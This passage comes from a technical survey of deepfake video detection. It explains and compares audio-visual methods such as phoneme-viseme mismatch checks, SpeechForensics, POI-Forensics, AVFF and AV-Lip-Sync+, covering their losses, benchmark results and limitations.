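Noise reduced FTCN's performance almost to chance, presumably because random noise changes every pixel from frame to frame and resembles flicker to filters that cover only one position. LTTD and TALL-Swin both keep some spatial context, which may help them tell noise from flicker. TALL-Swin scored high on the compression test but lower on heavily compressed FaceForensics++; the two tests differ in training data and strength of compression. Wang's team acknowledges that AltFreezing also loses accuracy on heavily compressed video and may miss fakes that an artist has edited by hand.

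### Smoother generators

Temporal detectors depend on generators leaving inconsistencies between frames. So far, there is limited evidence that smoothing these out defeats the detectors. The DeeperForensics-1.0 videos came from a generator trained to preserve motion between neighbouring frames, yet FTCN, a detector that relies mostly on temporal cues, scored 98.8 on them. The familiar footage made that test easier, but the smoothing had clearly not removed all the temporal traces.

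Temporal traces may also be less universal than Zheng's team hoped. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Spatiotemporal Adaptation for Generalized Face Forgery Video Detection*, found that different forgery methods leave distinct patterns in space and time, and concluded that a detector should adapt to new videos instead of relying on one general cue. Their network, pretrained on real faces and then frozen, feeds a small adaptive layer with two tasks. It classifies labelled videos from known methods, and it reconstructs frame features from unlabelled videos of the new kind. The loss is

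**L = λL_class + (1 − λ)L_reconstruct**

where λ sets the balance between the tasks. The method needs a supply of the new videos before it can adapt, though not their labels. Its scores therefore come from an easier setting than those of detectors that process the new videos only at test time.

In *Vulnerability-Aware Spatio-Temporal Learning for Generalizable Deepfake Video Detection*, Nguyen, Astrid and colleagues (2025) described the traces of forgery as becoming imperceptible both within and between frames. Their detector, FakeSTormer, combines several earlier ideas. It learns from self-blended videos instead of the output of particular generators, and it applies attention separately over space and time. An additional token for each frame and each patch position lets the network record which moments and which parts of the face look forged.

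## Checking whether the voice matches the face

The detectors described so far judge a video by its picture. Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2024) observe in *Understanding Audiovisual Deepfake Detection* that researchers long concentrated on the picture and often overlooked forged sound. But a person who alters a face or a voice has to make it match the other, and a detector can check whether the lips and speech match in timing and words, or whether the face and voice match in emotion and identity.

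### Lips that stay open on M, B and P

A speaker has to close the lips completely to pronounce M, B or P, and early lip-sync programs often failed to reproduce this. *Detecting Deep-Fake Videos from Phoneme-Viseme Mismatches* (Agarwal, Farid and colleagues, 2020) tests videos for this failure. A phoneme is a unit of sound, and a viseme is the mouth shape that goes with it. Many visemes vary with emphasis and volume, but the closed mouth for M, B and P does not, except in ventriloquists.

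Speech recognition software transcribes the soundtrack, a person corrects the transcript, and another program finds when each sound begins. The researchers then examine six video frames around the start of every M, B and P. The sound passes if the mouth is closed in at least one of them. They use three methods to judge whether the mouth is closed: a human analyst, a CNN trained on 15,600 frames of Barack Obama, and a measurement of brightness along a vertical line through the mouth. The brightness hardly changes along this line when the mouth is closed, but varies when it is open because the line crosses skin, bright teeth and the dark interior.

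Analysts found closed lips for 99.7% of these sounds in real videos. The rate was 76.8% in fakes from a program that redraws the mouth to fit new audio. In fakes made by typing new words for the speaker, it was 70.2% for short edits and 18.7% for longer ones. In four lip-sync fakes from Instagram and YouTube, it was 90.9%, but those videos contained only 66 such sounds.

The researchers report accuracy at different video lengths instead of AUC. A real 30-second clip contains about 21 of these sounds, with 0.03 mismatches expected, while an audio-driven fake of that length has about 4.5 mismatches. With an analyst judging the mouths, the method correctly classified 96.0% of real 30-second clips and 97.8% of audio-driven fakes. The brightness method reached 93.4% and 97.0%. The CNN did equally well on these videos but reached only 81.0% on the short text-driven edits, which show other people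 besides Obama.

### A learned dissonance score

Chugh, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Not made for each other*, trained a network to find mismatches without specifying which sounds to check. They cut each video into one-second segments. One CNN turns the frames of a segment into a vector of 1,024 numbers, f_v, and another turns the sound into a vector of the same length, f_a. The distance between the two is

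**d = ‖f_v − f_a‖**

A contrastive loss brings the vectors of matching pairs together and pushes the others apart:

**L = (1/N) Σ [ y d² + (1 − y) max(m − d, 0)² ]**

N is the number of training pairs, y is 1 for a real segment and 0 for a fake one, and m is a margin, which the researchers set to 0.99. For a real segment, only the first term counts, and any distance adds a penalty. For a fake one, only the second term counts, and the penalty disappears once the distance exceeds the margin. At a distance of 0.5, a real segment adds 0.25 and a fake one 0.24. At 1.2, the real segment adds 1.44 and the fake one nothing. (Chugh's team prints the labels the other way round, which contradicts its stated aim of bringing real pairs together.)

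The video's dissonance score is the average distance over its segments, and the video is classified as fake if the score is above a threshold. The total loss also includes cross-entropy for each stream, so the network learns to classify the picture and the sound separately.

On DFDC videos kept out of training, the AUC was 90.55, which the researchers had lowered from an earlier figure after finding an error in how they divided the data. In separate tests on a smaller part of DFDC, the contrastive loss alone gave 86.1, the picture alone 89.7, the sound alone 50.0 and the full method about 92. A mismatch between sound and picture was therefore weaker evidence than the picture alone, in a dataset where few soundtracks are altered.

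The contrastive loss also does not force the network to compare lips with speech. If the visual CNN recognises the texture of a fake face, it can reduce the loss by moving f_v away from f_a, whatever the person is saying. Results on other datasets fit this explanation. *Audio-Visual Person-of-Interest DeepFake Detection* (Cozzolino, Pianese and colleagues, 2022) reports that, after training on DFDC, the method had an AUC of 98.0 on the early release of DFDC, 64.7 on FakeAVCeleb and 65.3 on KoDF.

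### Emotion in the voice and the face

*Emotions Don't Lie* (Mittal, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2020) extracts emotion separately from the face and the voice and compares the two, along with other features of facial movement and speech. Its network trains on pairs of one real and one fake video. Chugh and colleagues list its AUC as 84.4 on the same selection of DFDC videos, and as 96.3 and 94.9 on the low- and high-quality versions of DeepfakeTIMIT.

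The DeepfakeTIMIT scores are weak evidence for the emotion cue. The dataset's soundtracks are all genuine, and a detector that looked only for warping in the picture scored above 99 on both versions. Chugh's team objects that people in forged videos may not show any emotion. Even when they do, a face swap keeps the original expression, which may still match the original voice.

### Feng, Chen and Owens: unusual delays

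Feng, Chen and Owens (2023) explain in *Self-Supervised Video Forensics by Audio-Visual Anomaly Detection* that recording and encoding errors often shift the sound of real videos by a few frames. At 25 frames per second, a three-frame shift is 120 milliseconds. A detector that flagged every video with sound and picture out of step would therefore fail. Because the shift usually stays constant through a real video, their detector learns how the delay behaves in real videos and flags unusual patterns.

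The first part is a synchronisation network. It takes five video frames, or 0.2 seconds, together with 0.2 seconds of sound, and gives a score φ for how well they match. For each frame, it compares the picture with the sound at every offset from 15 frames earlier to 15 frames later. That covers 600 milliseconds in each direction and gives 31 offsets. A softmax converts the scores to probabilities:

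**S(i, j) = exp(φ(V_i, A_j)) / Σ_k exp(φ(V_i, A_k))**

V_i is the picture around frame i, A_j is the sound around frame j, and k runs over the 31 offsets. If there were only three offsets, −1, 0 and +1, with scores of 1, 4 and 2, their probabilities would be 0.04, 0.84 and 0.11. Training on real speech videos minimises −log S(i, i), the penalty for giving the true pairing a low probability. In this example the penalty is 0.17. The network first learns to reject sound from other videos, then sound from other moments of the same video, which is harder.

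In the second part, a transformer models how these probabilities change over time. A two-second clip becomes 50 rows of 31 probabilities, one row per frame. The transformer reads the rows in order and predicts the next one. Its loss for frame i is

**L_i = −Σ_j x_ij log x̂_ij**

where x holds the actual probabilities and x̂ the predicted ones. It too trains only on real videos.

To score a new video, the detector adds up these losses. A high total means the sequence is unlikely for a real video. For example, suppose the sound of a real clip is three frames late throughout. After a few frames, the transformer might give that offset a probability of 0.9, so the loss is 0.11 if the next frame has the same offset. If a fake suddenly jumps to an offset with a predicted probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6. A constant delay therefore adds much less to the score than an erratic one.

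Feng's team tested the delay detector on 100 real and 500 fake videos from FakeAVCeleb. Its AUC averaged 94.5 over the four categories with an altered picture, ranging only from 93.7 to 95.8. The team also retrained other detectors on FakeAVCeleb, each time leaving out the category under test. Of these, RealForensics did better than the delay detector, with 97.1, while LipForensics averaged 91.1 and fell to 68.1 on one category. On real pictures with a cloned voice, the delay detector scored only 71.6, which is unexpected because cloned speech does not keep the original timing. On 200 KoDF videos, half real and half audio-driven fakes, its AUC was 86.9, although it was trained on English speech and KoDF is in Korean.

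When the model kept only the likeliest offset for each frame instead of all 31 probabilities, its AUC fell from 94.5 to 86.6, hardly better than the 86.0 from a simple model that ignored the order of the frames. A fake mouth may fit several offsets about equally well, and a single offset per frame doesn't record this.

All four of the altered-picture categories, including those with swapped faces, contain mouths redrawn by Wav2Lip. *SpeechForensics* later reported that the same method scored 93.9 on Wav2Lip fakes, but 52.8 and 53.9 on face swaps alone and 58.2 on FaceForensics++. Feng and colleagues had warned of this weakness. A face swap follows the original mouth movements, so the delay between sound and picture remains normal.

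### SpeechForensics: comparing what is said

*SpeechForensics* compares the content of the speech in the lips and the voice, as well as its timing. It uses AV-HuBERT, a speech network trained on about 1,760 hours of real talking faces. During training, the network predicts which group of speech sounds belongs in each hidden part of the picture and sound. It learns to represent speech similarly whether it receives the lips or the sound, and to use the surrounding speech as context.

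To score a video, the detector gives the network the lips alone and then the sound alone. This produces two vectors for each frame, v_t and a_t. The matching score is the average similarity of the two at the best overall shift:

**Score = max_δ (1/T) Σ_t cos(v_t, a_(t+δ))**

T is the number of frames, and δ is a shift of up to a fixed number of frames in either direction. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Taking the maximum over δ corrects for a constant recording delay. A low score indicates a fake. The detector needs no further training.

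A detector using AV-HuBERT reached an AUC of 97.6 on FaceForensics++, 99.0 on FakeAVCeleb without its voice-only fakes, and 91.7 on KoDF. The team had to download the original YouTube videos again to recover the sound for FaceForensics++. Although AV-HuBERT learned mainly from English, the AUC was at least 97.2 for every language group in that dataset. A lipreading network also transcribed the videos. Its transcripts of real videos were close to the spoken sentences, while its transcripts of fakes were often nonsense.

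The detector needed longer context to catch lip-synced fakes. A version that compared only 0.2-second pieces scored 88.7 out of 100 on FaceForensics++ but 0.10 on Wav2Lip fakes, meaning it almost always rated the fakes as better matched than the real videos. Wav2Lip fits each short piece of mouth movement closely to the sound, but over longer stretches the movements do not look like natural speech. The full detector scored 100 on the same fakes. Feng's detector also uses 0.2-second pieces but scored 93.9 on the Wav2Lip fakes, perhaps because it flags unusual patterns, including an unusually good match.

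The *SpeechForensics* detector also does better as clips get longer, up to 16 seconds. *DiMoDif* (2024) makes a similar comparison with two speech recognition models, one for the lips and one for the sound.

### LipFD: learning from lip-synced fakes

Liu, She and colleagues (2024) trained LipFD, the detector in *Lips Are Lying*, on real videos and copies altered with Wav2Lip. It looks for lip movements that do not match the sound over several frames and, like the later LipDA, for unnatural coordination between lip and head movements. A vision transformer from CLIP processes a single image that combines several frames with a spectrogram of their sound. Another encoder processes crops of the head, face and lips, and a small module assigns a weight to each crop. The loss is cross-entropy plus a term that favours the smaller crops over the whole head.

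On the team's own AVLips collection, LipFD's accuracy was 95.27% for Wav2Lip, 96.93% for MakeItTalk and 79.33% for TalkLip, and it had not trained on the last two. The reported AUCs of 95.27, 96.89 and 80.36 are almost identical to the accuracies, apparently because the team calculated them from real-or-fake answers at one threshold. They are therefore not comparable with AUCs based on ranking. LipFD also flagged 34% of the real videos in the TalkLip test, compared with 4% in the Wav2Lip test. The choice of generator does not affect real videos, so the real footage or the threshold must also have differed between the tests.

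LipFD may not rely much on sound. Removing its CLIP transformer, which processes the frames and the spectrogram together, lowered accuracy only from 95.27% to 95.07%, while removing the encoder for the crops lowered it to 72.52%. RealForensics, which uses no sound when scoring, reached 91.78% on AVLips without LipFD's advantage of training on Wav2Lip. *Detecting Lip-Syncing Deepfakes* (Datta, Jia and Lyu, 2025) later concentrated on the mouth itself, with a transformer that looks for inconsistencies between neighbouring frames and across the whole video. It also introduced a dataset made with five lip-sync generators.

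### Matching a person against reference footage

Instead of asking whether a video is fake, Cozzolino and colleagues ask whether it shows the person it claims to show. Their detector, POI-Forensics (POI stands for person of interest), turns the face and the voice in each three-second segment into two vectors of 256 numbers. It learns from real videos of 4,608 people in VoxCeleb2, with a contrastive loss that compares many segments at once:

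**L = −Σ_c log [ Σ_(k same person) exp(s(c, k)) / Σ_(k ≠ c) exp(s(c, k)) ]**

**s(c, k) = −‖x_c − x_k‖² / τ**

Here x_c is the vector for segment c, and s is its similarity to segment k. The constant τ is set to 0.01, so small distances have a large effect. The top sum covers other segments of the same person, and the bottom sum covers all other segments in the batch, which contains eight segments from each of eight people. Suppose there are only two other segments, one of the same person at a squared distance of 0.01 and one of someone else at 0.03. The exponentials are 0.37 and 0.05, and the loss is −log(0.37 / 0.42) = 0.13. The loss falls as the same person's segments move closer and other people's move away. Training adds up a loss of this kind for the face, the voice and the two combined.

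To check a video, the user supplies at least ten genuine videos of the person, each about 30 seconds long. The detector finds the most similar reference segment for the face, the voice and the two combined. It expresses each similarity in standard deviations from the norm for the person's genuine videos, keeps the lowest of the three values and averages it over the test video. If one such value follows a normal distribution, a threshold of −1.28 flags 10% of genuine segments, so the user can choose a threshold without any fakes.

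The detector's AUC averaged 94.6 over four datasets, compared with 92.3 for RealForensics. After heavy compression, its AUC was 93.9, while that of RealForensics fell to 69.4. A separate test on FakeAVCeleb and KoDF showed that the result depends on what the forger changed. The AUC was 96.0 when the forger altered the face and the voice belonged to someone else, as in an ordinary face swap, and 90.9 when only the voice was fake. When the forger altered the face but kept the right person's real voice, the AUC was 71.4, lower than the 78.3 the detector scored from the face alone. Much of the detector's strength therefore comes from recognising voices.

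Three seconds of video were enough for the detector to identify face swaps perfectly. For reenactments, its AUC rose from about 70 with three seconds to about 80 with 20 seconds, then levelled off. The detector does worse on faces in profile, and it cannot check a person without reference footage of them.

### Training without fakes

Feng's detector, SpeechForensics and POI-Forensics all learn only from real videos. Their scores therefore do not depend on which fakes were in a training set, and nobody has to collect examples when a new generator appears. They also cannot learn the quirks of a fake collection, such as unusual silence in its soundtracks.

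| Detector | Training videos | Source of the scores | FakeAVCeleb | KoDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissonance score | Real and fake (DFDC) | Cozzolino and colleagues | 64.7 | 65.3 |
| Delay sequences | Real | Feng and colleagues | 94.5 | 86.9 |
| Delay sequences | Real | *SpeechForensics* | 85.0 | 58.0 |
| SpeechForensics | Real | *SpeechForensics* | 99.0 | 91.7 |
| POI-Forensics | Real, plus reference footage | Cozzolino and colleagues | 94.1 | 89.9 |

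The two rows for delay sequences show how much the choice of test videos matters. Feng's team used only audio-driven fakes from KoDF, while SpeechForensics also included face swaps, which the delay method can hardly detect. RealForensics, which trains on fakes, outperforms the delay detector on FakeAVCeleb, so learning from fakes can still help.

Fakes also played some part in developing these detectors. Feng's team compared different features and ranges of delay on FakeAVCeleb, and the SpeechForensics team used fakes to compare different limits on the shift. A more basic problem is that a detector trained this way depends on a cue chosen in advance, so it misses any fake that leaves the cue intact and may flag any real video that lacks it.

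### Dubbing, off-screen speakers and good synchronisation

Poor recording sync is the easiest of these problems to correct. In the four internet fakes that Agarwal, Farid and their co-authors examined, the lips were closed for only 45.5% of the M, B and P sounds. After they shifted the whole soundtrack to the best position within one second either way, the lips were closed for 90.9%. Without this correction, a badly synchronised real video could look fake.

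A delay that changes during the video is harder to correct. *SpeechForensics* tested an alignment that could stretch or compress time, but the AUC on FaceForensics++ fell from 97.6 to 93.7. The paper suggests that the flexible alignment also improved the match in fakes. A slow network disrupts the timing of video calls. On WeChat calls with a network delay below 100 milliseconds, Liu and colleagues report an accuracy of up to 90.18% for LipFD.

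Dubbing and off-screen speech cause mismatches between voice and face even when the face is unaltered. In a news report with a voice-over, the person on screen may be silent or saying something else. A detector that compares lips with speech would probably flag such a video, and one that checks identity could flag it because the voice belongs to someone else. The published scores for SpeechForensics give little indication of how it handles such videos, because its developers removed FaceForensics++ videos in which the voice did not belong to the visible mouth. They also expect lower accuracy on videos with long silences or loud background music.

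Some dubbing is deceptive, but a voice-face mismatch score cannot distinguish it from an honest translation. In *Watch Those Words*, Agarwal, Hu and colleagues (2021) count deceptive dubbing among "cheapfakes", falsifications that need no sophisticated AI, and look for them by linking a person's facial movements to particular words.

Better lip-sync is a more lasting threat because it removes the mismatch between lips and speech that these detectors look for. Wav2Lip already defeats a detector that checks only short pieces of speech. TalkLip, trained using a lipreading network, aims to make the lips form the right words, the cue that SpeechForensics relies on. The SpeechForensics tests did not include TalkLip. *SAVe* (2026) combines audio-visual misalignment with visual artefacts, which gives the detector other evidence when the lips match the speech.

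## Combining sound and picture in one network

A network that receives both audio and video and trains on labelled fakes can use evidence besides how well the voice matches the face, such as a blurred mouth or a synthetic voice. This evidence is useful when a forger fits the lips closely to a cloned voice, or when a face swap leaves the original speech in place, because a score for that match does not help in those cases. Designers have to decide where in the network to combine the two streams and which labels to train on.

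### Early, intermediate and late fusion

Early fusion joins the two inputs, or their first features, and passes them through one network. LipFD, for example, puts video frames and a spectrogram into a single image. Late fusion runs a separate network on each stream and combines only their final feature vectors or scores. In intermediate fusion, the two networks exchange information at one or more layers. *Lightweight Joint Audio-Visual Deepfake Detection via Single-Stream Multi-Modal Learning Framework* (2025) argues that detectors joining the streams only at the end may underuse the connections between sound and picture, and that using two separate networks duplicates layers. Its detector mixes the two streams repeatedly inside one network.

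The simplest late fusion calls a video fake if either the sound network or the picture network does. If the networks give scores instead of yes-or-no answers, it takes the higher score. If the picture scores 0.1 and the voice 0.9, the maximum is 0.9, while the average is 0.5, which makes the fake voice easier to miss. However, false alarms add up. If each network wrongly flags 5% of real videos and their errors are independent, the pair flags 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of them. Combining scores also cannot reveal a genuine voice laid over genuine footage of someone else, because neither stream seems fake by itself.

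### Cross-attention from picture to sound

Intermediate fusion often uses cross-attention. If the rows of X_v are the video tokens and the rows of X_a are the audio tokens, then

**Q = X_v W_Q, K = X_a W_K, V = X_a W_V**

**CrossAttention(X_v, X_a) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V**

Cross-attention uses the same calculation as self-attention, with three learned matrices W and keys of length d, but each video token receives a weighted average of the audio values. The layer usually adds this average to the video token, so later layers can use both the picture and the sound the network associates with it. A second cross-attention layer can do the reverse, with audio queries and video keys and values.

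Suppose a frame with closed lips has the query (2, 0), and three slices of sound, "m", "a" and "s", have the keys (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 1). The dot products are 4, 0 and 0. Dividing by √2 and applying the softmax gives weights of 0.89, 0.05 and 0.05, so the frame receives mostly the features of "m". If the soundtrack contained only "a" and "s", both products would be 0 and the frame would receive an equal mix of their features.

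In cross-attention, a frame's weights over the soundtrack add up to 1 even when no sound fits the frame, so they do not measure a mismatch directly. Later layers have to learn to recognize when the weighted mixture of audio features does not fit the lips in the frame. The tokens also need position codes, since otherwise a frame showing closed lips could match an "m" spoken two seconds later.

### Four classes and one misleading label

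A video can have fake sound, a fake picture or both, so FakeAVCeleb has four classes: both real, only the voice fake, only the picture fake, and both fake. If the whole video has a single label, a genuine face with a cloned voice counts as fake. If the picture network correctly gives that face a 0.1 probability of being fake, its cross-entropy loss is 0.11 against the face's true label but 2.30 against the video's label. Training on the video's label therefore pushes the network to find signs of forgery in a genuine face.

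*A Multi-Stream Fusion Approach with One-Class Learning for Audio-Visual Deepfake Detection* (2024) cites earlier findings that whole-video labels can misinform the separate audio and visual feature extractors by marking a genuine voice or picture as fake when the other is faked. In FakeAVCeleb, this affects the audio network more, because 9,000 fakes have a genuine voice and only 500 have a genuine picture.

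Zhou and Lim (2021), in *Joint Audio-Visual Deepfake Detection*, gave the picture, the voice and the whole video a label each. The whole video is fake if either stream is, and the loss is the sum of three cross-entropies:

**L = ⅓ L_picture + ⅓ L_voice + ⅓ L_whole**

Labeling sound and picture separately does not correct an imbalance between real and fake examples within one stream. *A Unified Framework for Modality-Agnostic Deepfakes Detection* (2023) tested a model with a separate classifier for each stream on soundtracks alone. The model classified 97.54% of DFDC soundtracks correctly, but its F1 score, which combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flagged soundtracks that are fake, was only 66.67. DFDC has few fake voices, so high accuracy on its soundtracks is weak evidence that a model can detect them.

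### Zhou and Lim: a synchronisation stream

Zhou and Lim's detector takes three seconds of video, as 30 frames and 66,150 sound samples. One CNN processes the frames and a simpler one processes the raw sound. A third network, the sync-stream, receives features from both at four depths. To add the two sets of features, the detector first shortens the audio sequence to the length of the video sequence and copies each audio vector to every position in the frame. One version also uses cross-attention over time, so each moment in one stream can draw on every moment in the other.

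There was no large dataset with well-synchronised fakes in both audio and video, so Zhou and Lim made one from FaceForensics++ and DFDC. They converted real soundtracks to spectrograms, then used vocoders to turn these back into speech, which leaves traces of synthesis but preserves the timing. The test sets contain equal numbers of the four classes, and the table gives accuracy for each stream and for the whole video.

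| Version | FF++ picture | FF++ voice | FF++ whole | DFDC picture | DFDC voice | DFDC whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent networks | 98.41 | 93.06 | 95.83 | 79.90 | 98.28 | 89.36 |
| Late fusion of features | 99.21 | 92.26 | 94.25 | 80.65 | 98.07 | 89.15 |
| Sync-stream | 98.81 | 96.23 | 97.02 | 82.18 | 98.36 | 91.01 |
| Sync-stream with cross-attention | 98.81 | 96.03 | 97.62 | 82.39 | 98.95 | 90.84 |

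Late fusion, which combines only the final features of the sound and picture streams, did slightly worse than two unconnected networks. Zhou and Lim suggest that the streams learn at different speeds, and that the final features no longer contain the fine timing that shows whether lips and speech agree. Connecting the streams at several depths raised whole-video accuracy by 1.2 points on FaceForensics++ and 1.7 on DFDC. Cross-attention raised accuracy by another 0.6 points on FaceForensics++ but lowered it by 0.2 on DFDC, so most of the gain came from the connections rather than from attention.

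To test whether the network uses synchronisation, the researchers retrained it with soundtracks swapped between videos. Accuracy on whole videos fell from 97.62% to 95.44%, slightly below the independent networks. Matching sound and picture therefore accounts for the whole gain, which is only about two points.

The sync-stream helped more with unfamiliar fakes. Zhou and Lim ran four tests, each leaving one picture manipulation and one vocoder out of training. The picture network's average AUC was 92.2 alone and 97.1 in the joint model. Nearly all of the gain came from FaceSwap, where AUC rose from 73.06 to 90.48. LipForensics also averages 97.1 on these four methods without sound, but it needs pretraining on lipreading.

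### AVoiD-DF: a joint decoder

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *AVoiD-DF*, moved fusion into a transformer, again to find inconsistencies between sound and picture. An encoder adds information about space and time to the audio and visual tokens, a joint decoder combines them and learns how they relate, and a cross-modal classifier labels the video real or fake.

Later papers often use AVoiD-DF as a baseline on FakeAVCeleb, giving its accuracy as 83.7% and its AUC as 89.2. Its code page offers only part of the code and no trained weights, which makes the detector hard to test under new conditions. Papers also list the same 83.7% beside results from differently composed test sets, so newer detectors' margins over it are only rough.

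### AVFF: predicting one stream from the other

Oorloff, Koppisetti and colleagues argue in *AVFF* (2024) that a network trained only on a deepfake dataset learns whatever separates real from fake videos in that dataset. They therefore pretrain their detector on real speech, as RealForensics does, using 3.2-second clips from LRS3, a dataset of more than 400 hours of TED talks.

The program samples 16 frames from each clip and cuts them into 1,568 tokens, each covering a 16 × 16 pixel patch across two frames. It cuts the spectrogram of the sound into 384 tokens. Two transformers encode the streams separately, and the program divides the results into eight time slices. It then hides the sound in four slices and the picture in the other four, so every slice keeps one of the two. One small network predicts the hidden picture features from the sound, and another predicts the hidden sound features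 from the picture. Decoders then try to rebuild the original frames and spectrogram from the real and predicted features.

The pretraining loss has three parts:

**L = 0.01 L_contrast + L_rebuild + 0.1 L_adversarial**

L_contrast pulls the average sound and picture vectors of one clip together and pushes those of different clips apart. For N clips, the part that looks for the right picture for each sound is

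**L_(a→v) = −(1/2N) Σ_i log [ exp(a_i · v_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(a_i · v_j / τ) ]**

where a_i and v_i are the average vectors of clip i and τ is a constant. A matching term looks for the right sound for each picture. L_rebuild is the error on the hidden tokens. L_adversarial comes from an extra network that learns to tell rebuilt input from real input, which discourages blurry reconstructions.

In the second stage, Oorloff's team trains on FakeAVCeleb without hiding any of the input. The classifier receives each stream's actual features along with the features predicted for it from the other stream. The two sets should agree in real speech, but in a fake, the lip features predicted from the sound may differ from those in the picture.

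The ablations show that predicting each stream from the other improves detection. With the contrastive loss alone, AUC on FakeAVCeleb was 90.3, compared with 99.1 for the full method. Replacing the predicted features with a generic placeholder gave 93.1, and hiding slices at random instead of in opposite pairs gave 90.7. All of these versions receive both streams, so these comparisons do not measure what the sound contributes.

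The 98.6% accuracy is less impressive than the AUC, because a detector that always answered "fake" would score 97.5% on a test with FakeAVCeleb's overall mix of real and fake videos. Freezing the pretrained network and training only a new classifier gave 94.8% accuracy but an AUC of 85.3.

AVFF needs both sound and picture, and its developers expect problems with delayed sound, several speakers, and hands or masks over the mouth. Unlike picture-only detectors, it can also be affected by damage to the soundtrack. Added echo had little effect, noise and pitch changes lowered its scores slightly, and strong audio compression noticeably reduced its average precision, which measures the share of alarms that are correct as the detector catches more fakes.

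### AV-Lip-Sync+: fusing speech features

Shahzad, Hashmi and colleagues (2023), in *AV-Lip-Sync+*, build on AV-HuBERT, the speech network that SpeechForensics uses without further training. They run it three times on each video: on the lips and sound together, on the lips alone, and on the sound alone. Each run produces 768 numbers per frame. The detector subtracts the sound-only features from the lips-only features and keeps the absolute difference:

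**F_sync = |F_lips − F_sound|**

**F_fusion = F_joint ⊕ F_sync**

The symbol ⊕ means concatenating the two vectors, which gives 1,536 numbers per frame. A temporal convolutional network combines the frames and classifies the video. The loss is cross-entropy with one label for the whole video, and training also updates AV-HuBERT.

Shahzad's team split FakeAVCeleb by person, with 430 people in training and 70 in testing. Each test set has 70 real and 70 fake videos, so one video changes accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. On a test set with equal numbers of voice-only, picture-only and combined fakes, the full detector reached 99% accuracy, compared with 98% for the joint features alone and 95% for the differences alone. The difference between 99% and 98% is one or two videos.

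AV-HuBERT takes only the lips as its visual input, and the detector reached only 91% on each of two kinds of face swap. Adding ViViT, a video transformer that processes the whole face, raised this to 98% on one and 96% on the other. These fakes have genuine soundtracks, and the evidence the detector had missed was visual.

When Shahzad and colleagues froze AV-HuBERT, accuracy on the mixed test set fell from 99% to 76%. Freezing helped LipForensics, but that detector was tested on unfamiliar datasets. Shahzad and colleagues tested theirs on manipulation methods it had seen in training, where learning the traces of particular generators is an advantage.

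### How much the sound adds

Adding sound does not always improve a detector. *Evaluation of an Audio-Video Multimodal Deepfake Dataset using Unimodal and Multimodal Detectors* (2021) compared early networks on FakeAVCeleb. In the results reproduced by Shahzad and colleagues, a picture-only CNN reached 81.0% and a sound-only one 76.3%. Two ensembles that combined picture and sound networks by voting each reached 78.0%, less than the picture-only CNN. Three networks trained on both streams reached 50.0%, 67.4% and 51.5%. Later fusion detectors do far better, and *Detecting Audio-Visual Deepfakes with Fine-Grained Inconsistencies* (2024) reports that methods using both streams generally beat those using one, within and across datasets.

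Part of that advantage comes from the makeup of the tests. A picture-only detector cannot detect a cloned voice over a genuine picture, and a third of the fakes in the mixed test set used by Shahzad's team are of this kind. At best, such a detector would classify every real video and two-thirds of the fakes correctly, for an accuracy of 83.3%. LipForensics scored 76% and AV-Lip-Sync+ 99%, so about 16 of the 23 points between them were unattainable without sound.

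A second test set has equal numbers of videos from six manipulation methods, only one of which alters just the voice.

| Fakes in the test | LipForensics | AV-Lip-Sync+ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six methods | 86% | 96% | 10 points |
| Cloned voice only | 49% | 97% | 48 points |
| Mean of the five methods that alter the picture | 93.6% | 95.8% | 2.2 points |

The second row accounts for most of the ten-point difference. On fakes with an altered picture, the detector that uses sound scores about two points higher, and some of that gap may come from other differences between the two detectors. The result on cloned voices may also overstate how well the detector works, because fake soundtracks in FakeAVCeleb tend to begin with a short silence that a detector can learn to recognise.

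Experiments that remove a stream also suggest that combining sound and picture brings a modest benefit. In Chugh and colleagues' test on DFDC, adding sound raised the AUC by only about two points. In Zhou and Lim's experiments, training with sound raised the accuracy of the picture network by 0.4 points on FaceForensics++ and 2.5 on DFDC.

Oorloff and colleagues give the fairest comparison on unfamiliar fakes, because when they test a picture-only detector, they count a video as fake only if its picture is altered. All the detectors below were trained on FakeAVCeleb. The scores are AUCs, and for the first two columns the researchers left the tested category out of training.

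| Detector | Sound used at test time | Cloned voice only | Altered picture (mean) | KoDF | DFDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipForensics | No | – | 91.1 | 86.6 | 77.4 |
| RealForensics | No | – | 97.1 | 93.6 | 83.7 |
| Zhou and Lim | Yes | 73.3 | 88.1 | 82.1 | – |
| AVFF | Yes | 92.4 | 99.5 | 95.5 | 86.2 |

These detectors' scores differ more by whether they were pretrained on real speech than by whether they use sound when judging a video. Zhou and Lim's network, which has no such pretraining, scored below both picture-only detectors on altered pictures and on KoDF, and only 55.4 on one category of face swaps. AVFF beat RealForensics by about two points on each of those two tests and by 2.5 on DFDC, though RealForensics had the higher average precision on KoDF, 95.7 against 93.1. RealForensics also learned from sound during pretraining, so its picture network already has some of the benefit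 of the soundtrack.

The clearest reason to include sound is to catch fake voices. AVFF scored 92.4 on a voice cloner absent from its training data, but a result on one cloner is weak evidence of performance on newer ones.

### Five detectors and 110 viewers

Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2024), in *Unmasking Illusions*, compared detectors with people on the same 40 FakeAVCeleb videos, 20 real and 20 fake. Eight of the fakes had an altered picture and voice, eight only an altered picture and four only a cloned voice. The 110 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, knew that half of the videos were fake. They judged all 40 twice and learned the right answer after each video.

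| Judge | Streams | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers, average of both rounds | Both | 65.64% |
| LipForensics | Picture | 92.5% |
| AV-Lip-Sync | Both | 87.5% |
| AV-Lip-Sync+ | Both | 97.5% |
| CNN ensemble | Both | 97.5% |
| AVTENet, a transformer ensemble | Both | 97.5% |

The viewers' average confidence was 77.6%, well above their accuracy, and they called 59% of the videos real. A warning about typical flaws made no significant difference. Accuracy rose from 63.30% in the first round to 67.98% in the second, but the second round repeated the videos after viewers had seen the answers, so some of the gain may come from memory.

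The detectors did much better than people, but they had the advantage of training on hundreds of other people's videos made with the same programs. The gap might be different for a kind of fake that was new to both.

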